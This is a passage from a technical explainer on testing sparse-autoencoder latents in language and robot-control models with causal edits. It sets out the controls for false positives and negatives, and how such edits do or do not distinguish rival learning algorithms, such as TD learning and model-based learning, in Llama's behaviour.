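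A researcher can check this with gradients before making any edit, by calculating the slope of the log-odds of L along the latent's decoder direction at an earlier token that carries the outcome. If the latent works like a TD error, the slope should be positive when the outcome followed L and negative when it followed R. If the latent only favours one answer, the slope would have the same sign in both cases.

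## Off-target effects and the controls that detect them

Editing even a well-chosen latent can give a misleading result. In a false positive, the model's behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts, but for a reason unrelated to the variable. In a false negative, the model uses the variable, but the edit hardly changes its behaviour. Researchers guard against both with controls, which are further edits or measurements that would show the same problem without involving the variable.

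### How much of a drop a control can explain

Suppose a model plays a game with two options and earns a reward on 80% of its choices, where random play would earn 50%. Ablating its TD latent lowers the rate to 60%, while a Q-learner without its error signal should fall to 50%. As a control, the researchers ablate another latent in the same block and on the same tokens. This latent is about as active as the TD latent but unrelated to the TD error, and ablating it lowers the rate to 65%. Each ablation also lowers the model's score on a grammar test from 95% to 85%. Most of the drop in reward after ablating the TD latent may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than the loss of the TD error.

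The control accounts for 15 of the 20 points, so only the other 5 could come from losing the TD error. Grammar scores fell equally after both edits, which suggests that the edits did about the same general damage. If grammar had fallen further when the researchers ablated the TD latent, some of those 5 points would probably come from general damage too.

Subtraction can understate the effect, because damage and a lost error signal both push the model towards the same 50%. Suppose the damage makes the model pick at random on a fraction $d$ of its choices. For the control,

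$$(1-d) \times 80 + d \times 50 = 65,$$

so $d = 0.5$. If ablating the TD latent does the same damage, the undamaged half of the choices must earn 70% to give an overall rate of 60%. The algorithm predicts 50% for those choices, so the model shows a third of the predicted drop.

Even this difference may be due to chance. With 200 independent choices under each edit, the difference between 60% and 65% has a standard error of about 4.8 points. For 5 points to equal two standard errors, the researchers would need roughly 750 choices per edit. They would also need more than one control. If edits to many control latents gave rewards that averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 4 points, about one in ten of those edits would lower the reward to 60% or less.

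### Reconstruction error

Some of the damage can come from the autoencoder itself, when researchers replace the activation vector with an edited reconstruction. At layer 31 of the robot-control model OpenVLA, an unedited reconstruction roughly halved the success rate. Jin and colleagues found that success fell to 0% at layer 16 and 0.2% at layer 24, although the autoencoders there explained 99.9% and 99.8% of the variance.

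They attribute this to the way OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. A small error can change a value, and the mistakes build up as the robot moves. A second model, π0.5, outputs continuous movements instead, and its success rate stayed above 95% with a reconstruction at any tested layer. The share of variance explained therefore can't replace a test of the model's behaviour.

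Reconstruction error usually causes false positives, because the edited model does worse than the untouched one whichever latent the researchers change. It can also cause false negatives. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the unedited reconstruction already reduces the success rate to zero, so ablating an important latent couldn't lower it further. The control is to use the unedited reconstruction as the baseline. If this baseline does much worse than the untouched model, the researchers should use the edit that keeps the reconstruction error.

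However, the error they keep may contain the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test for this by removing everything the latents contribute while leaving the error in place. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector on the task, the edit is

$$x' = \bar{x} + (x - \hat{x}).$$

They compare the result with that of replacing the vector by $\bar{x}$ alone. If performance falls equally in both cases, the error contains little information needed for the task. If the model still performs well with the error in place, the error carries useful information, and ablating a latent could have little effect even though the model uses the variable.

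### Latents that also carry other information

Ablating a latent removes everything it carries, which may be why Llama began making invalid moves in Little Alchemy 2. Bal found another sign that a single latent can carry several concepts. In the public autoencoder for GPT-2, a handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, and this happened with three separately built sets of concepts. Most of these matches weren't close, so they don't prove that the latents carried all those concepts, but they show how easily a search can return the same latent for very different variables.

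Latents that serve more than one function cause false positives, which applying the same edit on unrelated tasks can expose. Jin and colleagues selected latents that changed at particular moments of a robot's task, such as a grasp. Ablating these latents lowered success almost equally on the tasks they were selected for and on other tasks. The researchers concluded that many of the latents contribute to movements the tasks share. If they had tested only the intended tasks, the effect would have looked much more specific.

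The unrelated task should require similar general abilities, so a short factual question is a weak control for a game of 30 episodes. A closer control would use the same game transcripts but ask how many points the model received in the last episode. A model that has lost only its TD error should still answer correctly. If it can't, the edit may have removed information about the points.

Researchers should also record the probability of the right answer, not just accuracy. If that probability falls from 0.99 to 0.70, accuracy doesn't change, because the right answer is still the most likely one. Judged by accuracy alone, two edits could seem equally harmless on the unrelated task even though one does far more damage in the game.

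### Decoder directions that overlap

An edit can also affect another variable whose direction is similar. Suppose a later block reads a quantity along the unit vector $d_j$. If a researcher adds $s\,d_i$ to the activation vector, that reading changes by

$$s\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

In the toy case from the first section, $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6$. Zero-ablating latent 1 subtracts $2d_1$, which lowers the reading along $d_2$ by 1.2 even though the researcher never edited latent 2.

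Real overlaps are usually smaller. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.10 between the decoder directions of latents for single words, compared with 0.02 among other latents. An overlap of 0.10 matters little at ordinary strengths, but it can produce false positives when an edit is strong. Suppose two such latents usually have an activation of 5. If a researcher steers along one of them with a strength of 50, the reading along the other direction rises by 5, as much as if the model had activated that latent at its usual level.

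When zero-ablation subtracts $f_i\,d_i$, a common control adds a vector of the same length in a random direction. This tests whether any change of that size would alter the behaviour. It doesn't test for overlap with other latents, because a random direction in a large network is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In Llama 3 70B's 8,192-dimensional residual stream, the overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$, roughly a ninth of the overlap between the single-word latents.

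A stricter control is to edit the latents whose directions overlap most with the matched latent's direction, using the same edit size. If editing one of them changes the choices more than editing the matched latent does, the variable probably lies closer to that neighbour. Researchers can also pass the edited activation vector through the encoder again and list which other latents changed. This is quick, but it only reveals side effects on quantities that the autoencoder represents.

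### One variable split over several latents

A single latent may carry so little of a variable that ablating the latent has little effect. Makelov and colleagues studied this problem in GPT-2 Small, on a task where earlier research had worked out the model's main steps. The model has to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed a letter to" with the name that appears only once, here Anna.

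Three variables describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov and colleagues first built a vector for every value of each variable. To get the vector for "the other name is Anna", they averaged the activations over all such sentences and subtracted the overall average. To change the name from Anna to Mary, they then used

$$x' = x - u_{\text{Anna}} + u_{\text{Mary}}.$$

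One experiment compared each edit with replacing the whole activation vector with the one from a sentence that actually contained the new value. The two interventions led the model to predict the same word in more than 80% of cases at every location tested. Each variable therefore directly affects the output, and swapping one vector for another is enough to change it.

They then tried to make the same changes by editing sparse-autoencoder latents. For each sentence, a search picked the latents whose removal or addition brought the activation vector closest to the target. The test was generous because the chosen latents could differ from sentence to sentence and didn't need a clear meaning. With autoencoders trained on the task's sentences, changing two to six latents could alter the order and, to a small extent, the other name. With autoencoders trained on general web text, a measurable effect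 often required changing 32 or more latents.

An experimenter who ablated one latent in these web-text autoencoders might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 ignores the variable. Editing many latents risks a false positive instead, because the large edits often removed nearly all of the original reconstruction, and replacing an entire activation vector will change the output whatever the latents represent.

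Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed at random values throughout training. These did much worse than ordinary autoencoders trained on the same sentences, so training had found useful directions. But they did about as well as the autoencoders trained on web text, though that comparison isn't entirely fair because the random versions were trained on the task's own sentences. Still, being able to control a model through dozens of latents may be weak evidence about what those latents represent.

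The test was mostly uninformative for the repeated name because the unedited model often already agreed with the target prediction, leaving little room for an edit to increase that agreement. Swaps that don't change the algorithm's output have the same problem.

Some variables were split much more finely than seemed necessary. The order of the names has only two values, but at one location the autoencoders divided it among ten or more latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of sentences. If ten latents divide the sentences equally and ablating any one lowers accuracy from 90% to 50% on the sentences where it is active, the average drop over all sentences is only 4 points, which an experimenter could easily dismiss.

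At that location, the autoencoders also found hardly any latents for the repeated name, although the model used it. Ablating either name's vectors changed the output by a similar amount, but the other name's vectors were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank those longer vectors, the autoencoders found more latents for the repeated name. They call this occlusion. A search for matched latents can therefore fail because a slightly stronger variable shares the same activation vector.

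A useful control for both problems is to edit along a direction built from labelled examples, as Makelov and colleagues did. For the TD error, researchers could fit the activation vector to the algorithm's errors and remove the part that varies with them. If this changes the model's choices as predicted but ablating the latent doesn't, the latent probably carries only part of the signal. Researchers could then add related latents to the edit and see whether the effect grows. Makelov and colleagues studied one task in one small model and didn't tune their autoencoders thoroughly, so the number of latents needed may be quite different with other tasks, models or autoencoders.

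### General latents that specific ones replace

Ablation can also miss a variable because the latent is inactive in some cases where it should be active. Bal describes earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, who call this problem absorption. A latent seems to represent a general concept but doesn't activate on certain examples because a more specific latent activates instead. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

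The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the network represents "better than expected" along a unit vector $g$, and "better than expected after going Right" adds a second, perpendicular unit vector $s$. The autoencoder can represent $g + s$ with two latents, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. It can also reconstruct the same vector with a single latent, with direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the single latent.

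The general latent is then active only after Left. Ablating it stops the model from learning about Left but not about Right, because the specific latent still supplies $g$. Researchers who average over both actions see half the predicted effect and may conclude that the model relies only weakly on the TD error.

Researchers can detect the problem by measuring the effect separately after each action. They can also look for steps where the algorithm's error is large but the latent is zero, then check which other latents are active there. Ablating those latents along with the general one should produce the missing half of the effect.

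### Activations the model never produces

An edit can put the model into a state that no input would produce, where the remaining layers may behave differently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple case to show how easily this happens. Suppose all natural activation vectors lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed. A swap that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs naturally, even though each coordinate has a normal value.

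Grant and colleagues also found such differences in real models. In Llama 3 8B, they passed 2,000 activation vectors from layer 25 through a public autoencoder without editing any latent. The reconstructions as a group were further from ordinary activations than ordinary activations were from each other. They point out that this alone doesn't make the results of such experiments wrong. If the next layer has weights $W$ and a change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the change can't affect what that layer computes.

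To show how an unnatural activation can produce a false positive, they built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4). \end{aligned}$$

The network answers A if any unit is active and B if none is. The edit adds the average difference between the A vectors and the B vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B vector.

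| Activation vector | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

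Both edited vectors give the answer A, so the answer alone doesn't show that the first vector produces it only through $u_3$, which is inactive for every natural input. When Grant and colleagues moved this vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors, $u_3$ became inactive and the answer returned to B. They designed the network to show this problem, so the result doesn't indicate how often it happens in trained models.

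They then extended the example to show that an edit that seems harmless in one context can cause errors in another. They added a third class, C, and a context value that normally leads to C only when it is at least 1. After the edit, any value above 0.75 leads to C. A researcher who tested the edit only at lower values would see the expected answer A every time. This is another reason to test an edit in varied prompts, including prompts from outside the task.

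Swaps can have a high success rate and still produce unnatural activations. In another artificial task, Grant and colleagues compared two ways of finding the directions to swap. Both produced the predicted answer in more than 99% of swaps, but one method's edited activations were more than four times as far from natural ones as the other's. Across many such runs, larger distances correlated with worse results when they applied the same directions to new classes.

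As a precaution, researchers can start with small changes that keep the latent within its usual range. They can also measure the distance between edited and natural activations, and count the normally inactive later units that become active in that context. If the effect appears only outside the latent's usual range, or disappears when they move the edited activations back towards natural ones, it is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

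### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also understate a component's importance because the rest of the network compensates for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They measured each layer's importance on factual prompts in two ways. The first was its direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred next word. The second was how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated.

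Ablation should have at least as large an effect, because it also disrupts the layers that depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, however, its effect was smaller. In the detailed examples, ablating an earlier attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the preferred word.

Some of the missing effect was instead due to later feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Some of these layers normally push the preferred word's logit down, but they did so less after McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that had raised it. The logit therefore fell by less than the removed contribution, even without a replacement for the lost information.

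Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when ablating single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct next token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, and the ablation shows only 40% of the head's direct contribution.

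Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. The amount varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. On some tokens, self-repair more than made up for the removed head, and the model predicted the correct token better without it.

Part of the effect comes from a routine step in the network. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$, which grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head's output often shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is amplified. With later attention heads and feed-forward layers unchanged, the logit changes by

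$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

For example, if the logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the amplification adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The choice of ablation affects the scaling too. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens with zero-ablation, 98.75% with mean-ablation, and 90.66% when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For another head, zero-ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping to predict it. Researchers should therefore run both mean-ablation and zero-ablation.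 If only one changes the model's behaviour, the effect may come more from the replacement value than from the loss of the variable.

These experiments removed attention heads and whole layers rather than latents, but a later block can respond to any change in the residual stream. Self-repair may explain why the TD error quickly reappeared in Llama after an ablation, and why one of the maze models kept using connections that researchers had removed.

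Information can also survive without any response from later layers. Cho and colleagues ablated single-word latents and checked the word's rank in the same layer as the edit. In two Gemma 2 models, the rank stayed within twice its original value for 62–71% of the latents, and the word recovered even more often with LlamaScope. The rest of the activation vector must still have contained information about these words, so later layers did not have to restore it.

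As with the maze connections, researchers can tell these cases apart by trying to decode the variable right after the edit and again in later layers. If they can still decode it right after the edit, they should ablate more latents. If they can decode it only in later layers, they can edit several layers at once, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

Researchers can also prevent compensation by holding the outputs of later layers at their original values. This works for a latent that directly raises the logit of a word. It is a poor choice for the TD error, which has to pass through later layers to change the values and then the choice. Holding all of those layers fixed would remove the effect the researcher wants to measure.

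### Matching the control latents

The choice of control latent can decide whether a result looks specific. In OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues ablated latents whose activity changed at important moments, and success fell by 19.2 percentage points on average. When they ablated randomly chosen active latents, it rose by 0.7 points. But random latents may be much less active than the first group, so latents chosen for their high average activity are a better comparison. Ablating those lowered success by 4.5 points. The much larger drop for the first group is fairly good evidence that high activity alone doesn't explain its effect.

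The same comparison gave a different result in the part of π0.5 that produces the robot's movements. The table shows the average change in success at each layer tested.

| Layer | Latents that change at important moments | Latents with high average activity | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −0.7 |
| 5 | −95.6 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
| 11 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −8.1 |
| 17 | −81.2 | −96.4 | −7.1 |

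The first group looks highly specific when compared with the random latents, but not when compared with the very active latents. The first group and the very active group share about 44% of their latents, which accounts for some of the similarity. Jin and colleagues conclude that this part of the model is broadly sensitive to edits, not that the latents represent particular moments.

A control latent should be active about as often and as strongly as the matched latent on the edited tokens. Cho and colleagues used controls whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested latent's. The least-correlated latent in the Two-Step Task may not have met this standard, since it was probably almost always inactive.

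A control latent's layer matters because similar edits can have very different effects in different layers. Cho and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, ablating single-word latents lowered the word's logit 13–30 times as much in late layers as in early ones. A control from another layer could therefore make an ordinary latent look unusually important, or hide the effect of an important one.

Matching controls for effect size takes more care. Researchers can choose controls whose ablation changes the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text about as much as ablating the matched latent does. Matching on the game itself would remove the difference they are looking for, because it would keep only controls whose ablation lowers the reward as much as ablating the matched latent does.

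Testing latents at several strengths gives information that a single ablation can't. Jin and colleagues scaled latents in π0.5 between zero and their normal strength, and success rose from almost nothing to normal over a narrow range. A test at only one strength could have suggested either no effect or total failure, depending on the strength chosen. Scaling a TD error is predicted to have a more gradual effect, so a sudden collapse at one strength would point to damage.

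Success at the task can also hide side effects. In two tasks where a robot moves a bowl, Jin and colleagues scaled latents up to 1.5 times their normal strength. In one task, a latent selected for its activity made the robot lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and the robot still succeeded in all 20 trials. In the other, a randomly chosen latent raised the lift by 6.1 cm, with success in all 30 trials. These are among the strongest results from the six latents tried in each task. Even so, a randomly chosen latent can produce a clean and seemingly purposeful change in behaviour.

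| Confound | Usual error | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstruction itself harms the model | False positive; false negative if performance is already at its minimum | Run the reconstruction without an edit; keep the reconstruction error |
| The reconstruction error contains the variable | False negative | Remove everything the latents contribute but keep the error |
| The latent carries other information | False positive | Unrelated tasks; other questions about the same transcript |
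| Decoder directions overlap | False positive, mostly at high doses | Edit neighbouring latents; check which other latents change; use smaller doses |
| The edit is large enough to disrupt the model in any direction | False positive | Random directions of equal length; a range of doses |
| Several latents share the variable | False negative | Edit the whole group; edit along a direction built from labelled examples |
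| A stronger variable hides it from the autoencoder | False negative, because the search finds no matched latent | Edit along a direction built from labelled examples |
| A more specific latent absorbs part of the variable | False negative in some contexts | Measure each context separately; ablate the specific latent too |
| An edit of many latents replaces most of the activation | False positive | Repeat it with an autoencoder that has random decoder directions |
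| The edited activation is unlike any natural one | Mostly false positive | Stay within the usual range; check for normally silent units; compare mean- and zero-ablation |
| Later layers compensate | False negative | Decode the variable after the edit and in later layers; edit several layers; compare mean- and zero-ablation |
| Any ablation of an active latent lowers performance | False positive | Several control latents matched for activity, position and effect on unrelated text |

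## Which algorithms a successful edit can tell apart

Even an edit with no off-target effects can fail to show which algorithm a model uses. If a model stops learning once researchers remove a latent that tracks the TD error, the model probably learned from whatever signal that latent carries. But TD learning is only one way to learn from surprises, and a model that learns in another way may fail after the same edit.

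### Four learners in the fruit game

In the Two-Step Task, the first move leads to a fruit and the second earns points. At least four kinds of learner could play it.

- A TD learner gives a value to both moves, and reaching a better fruit than expected raises the value of the first move.
- A myopic learner tracks only immediate points. Its error is $r - Q$, which is always zero after the first move because that move never pays.
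- A look-up rule remembers the episode that earned the most points and repeats its moves. Its surprise signal is the gap between the latest total and the best one so far.
- A model-based learner estimates how often each move leads to each fruit and what each fruit pays, then works out the best first move from these estimates.

Nearly all of the candidate algorithms lose points if a researcher ablates their surprise signal. The TD learner stops learning about either move. The myopic learner, which already chose its first move at random, now chooses its second at random too. The look-up rule never detects a better episode, so it keeps repeating the first one, which was random. A model-based learner that revises its estimates after each surprise also stops improving. But a model-based learner that recomputes its estimates from the whole transcript before every choice is unaffected, because it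 doesn't need a surprise signal. Llama's loss of points after the ablation therefore counts against this last learner, but hardly helps to choose among the others.

Reversing the signal also does little to tell the algorithms apart. The TD learner comes to avoid the moves with the highest reward, and so does the myopic learner on its second move. A look-up rule with a reversed comparison stores the worst episode and repeats it. A reversal in behavior would therefore be consistent with all three.

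### An unexpected fruit

The first move separates the learners better. Suppose the game has three fruits. The better move earns 3 points at the apple, 5 at the orange and 1 at the lemon, and the other move always earns 0. The model learns this from practice episodes that start at a fruit. Full episodes then follow in which Left and Right both lead to the apple, until both first moves are worth 3.

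Now the researcher adds an episode in which Left unexpectedly leads to the orange. The model already correctly predicts that the second move in that episode will earn 0 points, so the score gives it no new information. How likely is the model to go Left next time?

With a discount factor of 1, the TD error on reaching the orange is 0 + 5 − 3 = 2. A learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of Left to 4, and with an inverse temperature of 1 the probability of Left is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73. For the myopic learner, that probability stays at 0.50 because it has never received points for a first move. It also stays at 0.50 for the look-up rule, because that rule's best episode began at the orange and contains no first move.

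The model-based learner updates its estimate $T$ of the chance that Left leads to the orange:

$$T \leftarrow T + \eta\,(1 - T).$$

Plain counting follows the same rule, with $\eta = 1/n$ on the $n$th try. If $\eta = 0.5$, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, and Left is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. The TD learner reached the same value, so we can't tell the two learners apart by their unedited choices.

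The table gives the probability of Left under each edit to the surprise signal. In the last column, the researcher copies the signal from an otherwise identical episode in which Left leads to the lemon.

| Learner | No edit | Set to zero | Reversed | Copied from the lemon episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Myopic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Look-up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
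| Model-based, learns from surprise | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 or 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Model-based, recounts the transcript | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Reversing the signal gives the surprise-driven model-based learner an estimate of −0.5 for the orange and 1.5 for the apple. Left is then worth 2, the same as for the TD learner. If the model can't represent a negative chance, the estimates don't change and the probability is 0.50.

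Only the last column clearly separates these two learners. The TD error is 2 for the orange and −2 for the lemon, because the orange is better than expected and the lemon is worse. The model-based learner's surprise is the same for both. A single latent can carry only the size of that surprise, so copying its value from one episode to the other changes nothing. This contrast would disappear if the researcher swapped a larger group of latents that also identified the fruit.

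Demircan and colleagues ran something close to this trial when they recorded Llama in a version of the game where the moves began to lead to different fruits. They don't report Llama's first choices after the change, with or without an edit.

### How the Llama study compared the rivals

Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than the myopic learner did, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864. But the paired $t$ of −3.40 over 100 runs means that the average difference was only 0.34 times the standard deviation across runs. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the myopic learner fitted better in about 37% of runs.

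Demircan and colleagues also tested a look-up model. In each state, it scores the action taken there in the best episode as 1 and any other action as 0, then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Even with the softmax temperature fitted to Llama's choices, the look-up model predicted those choices less well than Q-learning did in the Two-Step Task.

The harder Grid World separated the two models more clearly. The grid was 7 by 7 instead of 5 by 5, and each episode began at a random location. Llama still learned to predict the Q-learning agent's moves, while the look-up model stayed near chance. The difference was clearest in states that had appeared before only in the middle of a route. There the look-up model predicted moves at random, while Llama's probabilities matched those of a Q-learning agent that sometimes explores at random. In both grids, Llama's latents also correlated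 more strongly with Q-values than with the look-up model's values, and the gap was wider in the larger grid.

This is good evidence against that look-up rule, but the rule was bound to do badly in the new grid. If the agent still lost a point for every step before the goal, the best episode would begin next to the goal. It would record a move for only one state, leaving the rule to guess in the other 47. A stronger alternative would store, for each state, the first move of the highest-scoring path recorded from there. It could handle new starting points without computing a TD error at every step. It would differ from Q-learning where the best route joins parts of two episodes, because only Q-learning can combine them.

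The transition-counting rival appears only in the graph task, where Llama's latents matched it less well than they matched the successor representation. Demircan and colleagues didn't fit a model-based learner to Llama's choices in either of the tasks with rewards, although it is probably the hardest rival to rule out there. Suppose a Q-learner keeps replaying every transition it has seen until its average error for each action is zero. Its values then satisfy

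$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for that action and $\hat T$ is the share of past tries that led to $s'$. A model-based learner solves the same equation using its counts. In the Grid World, the reference algorithm averaged its error over all past transitions, which brings it closer to this case.

Without replay, a change in a fruit's reward would distinguish the model-based learner from the Q-learner. Suppose the orange gives no reward in new practice episodes. The model-based learner stops preferring Left at once, while the Q-learner has to go Left again before its preference changes. Full replay removes this difference too.

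The researchers made all these comparisons without edits. The edits could have helped them choose among the rival algorithms only if they had worked out what each edit would do under each algorithm.

### Several algorithms that fit one network

Testing more rival algorithms and making more edits may not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They counted 56 algorithms, within a depth limit, that build XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks that A or B is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A".

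They tested two of them on the network with interchange interventions, trying every group of units that might hold each intermediate value. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways. A second search, which began with parts of the network, found 85 smaller circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each.

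The problem grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect fits rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of perfect fits, but the effect levelled off after four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

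The problem may be less severe in a language model than in these networks. XOR has only four input combinations and a one-bit answer, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. A long game gives a choice probability at every step, and a wrong algorithm's forecast can fail at any of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear there.

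They also question whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict and control a model can use any algorithm that predicts its behavior correctly. On that view, it doesn't matter whether Llama is a TD learner or a model-based learner, as long as both algorithms predict the effect of the planned edits. But the distinction matters for the claim that Llama has learned to do TD learning, because the two kinds of learner would behave differently under edits nobody has tried yet.

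### Maps that do the computation themselves

The second argument concerns how researchers locate a variable. They can apply a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activation vector and assign some of the resulting coordinates to the variable. To intervene, they replace those coordinates with the ones from another input, then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to an activation vector. If $\phi$ is a rotation, each coordinate corresponds to a direction in activation space.

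Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, swaps can make almost any network match almost any algorithm perfectly. Their theorem has five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer can produce every output, given a suitable activation vector;
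- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions make such a match possible. A sufficiently complicated map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from the activation vector, because that vector identifies the whole input. Since each output has some activation vector that produces it, the inverse map can return one that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the result into an output.

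The researchers showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used the name-completion task from the earlier example with Anna and Tom, and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable is the order of the names. With non-linear maps, swaps succeeded 100% of the time even in language models whose weights were still random. These maps also worked, though less accurately, on two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model that had learned the task.

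However, the theorem guarantees that a map exists only for the inputs it covers. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing on new names, or on games with new payouts, can therefore show whether a map has memorised the answers.

### How much a single latent constrains the search

A latent is a much simpler map. Its encoder and direction are trained without the algorithm's answers, and an edit can only move the activation vector along that direction. The map cannot compute a TD error from the transcript and then convert it into an activation that produces the right move.

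The researcher still picks the latent, but this choice leaves little room for success by luck. In the Two-Step Task, there were at most about 2,400 active candidates. Even a researcher who picked the one whose edits worked best could expect it to match only about 11 yes-or-no results by luck, since $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. The search could not explain a latent that passed several hundred swaps in which the answer should change.

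This is a good reply to Sutter and colleagues but only a partial one to Méloux and colleagues. Fixing the latent leaves only one possible location for the variable, but different algorithms could still use a variable in that location. In the fruit example, the latent is the same in every row of the table, and two of the learners still agree when the researcher sets it to zero.

The restriction can also lead researchers to miss a TD error that the model uses. If the model stores the error along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, editing one latent could fail. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when researchers have reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly, but admit that they have no formal justification for preferring them. Researchers could give each rival algorithm the same kind of map and the same amount of data, then compare them on new games.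 A flexible map would help all the rivals, so a clear difference between their scores would still be informative.

### Latents against other methods in a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measures how well different methods locate the variables of a proposed algorithm. It mostly reports interchange intervention accuracy on fixed pairs of prompts, and it includes only prompts that the model answers correctly without an edit.

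The latents came from public autoencoders trained on general text. The researchers learned a mask that selected whichever latents made the swaps most accurate, so a variable could be matched to several latents. They also learned masks over single entries of the activation vector and over principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Distributed alignment search learns its own directions from the algorithm's answers. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

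The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets.

| Variable | Learned directions | Single entries | Principal components | Latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, questions about colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
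| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carried 1 in an addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

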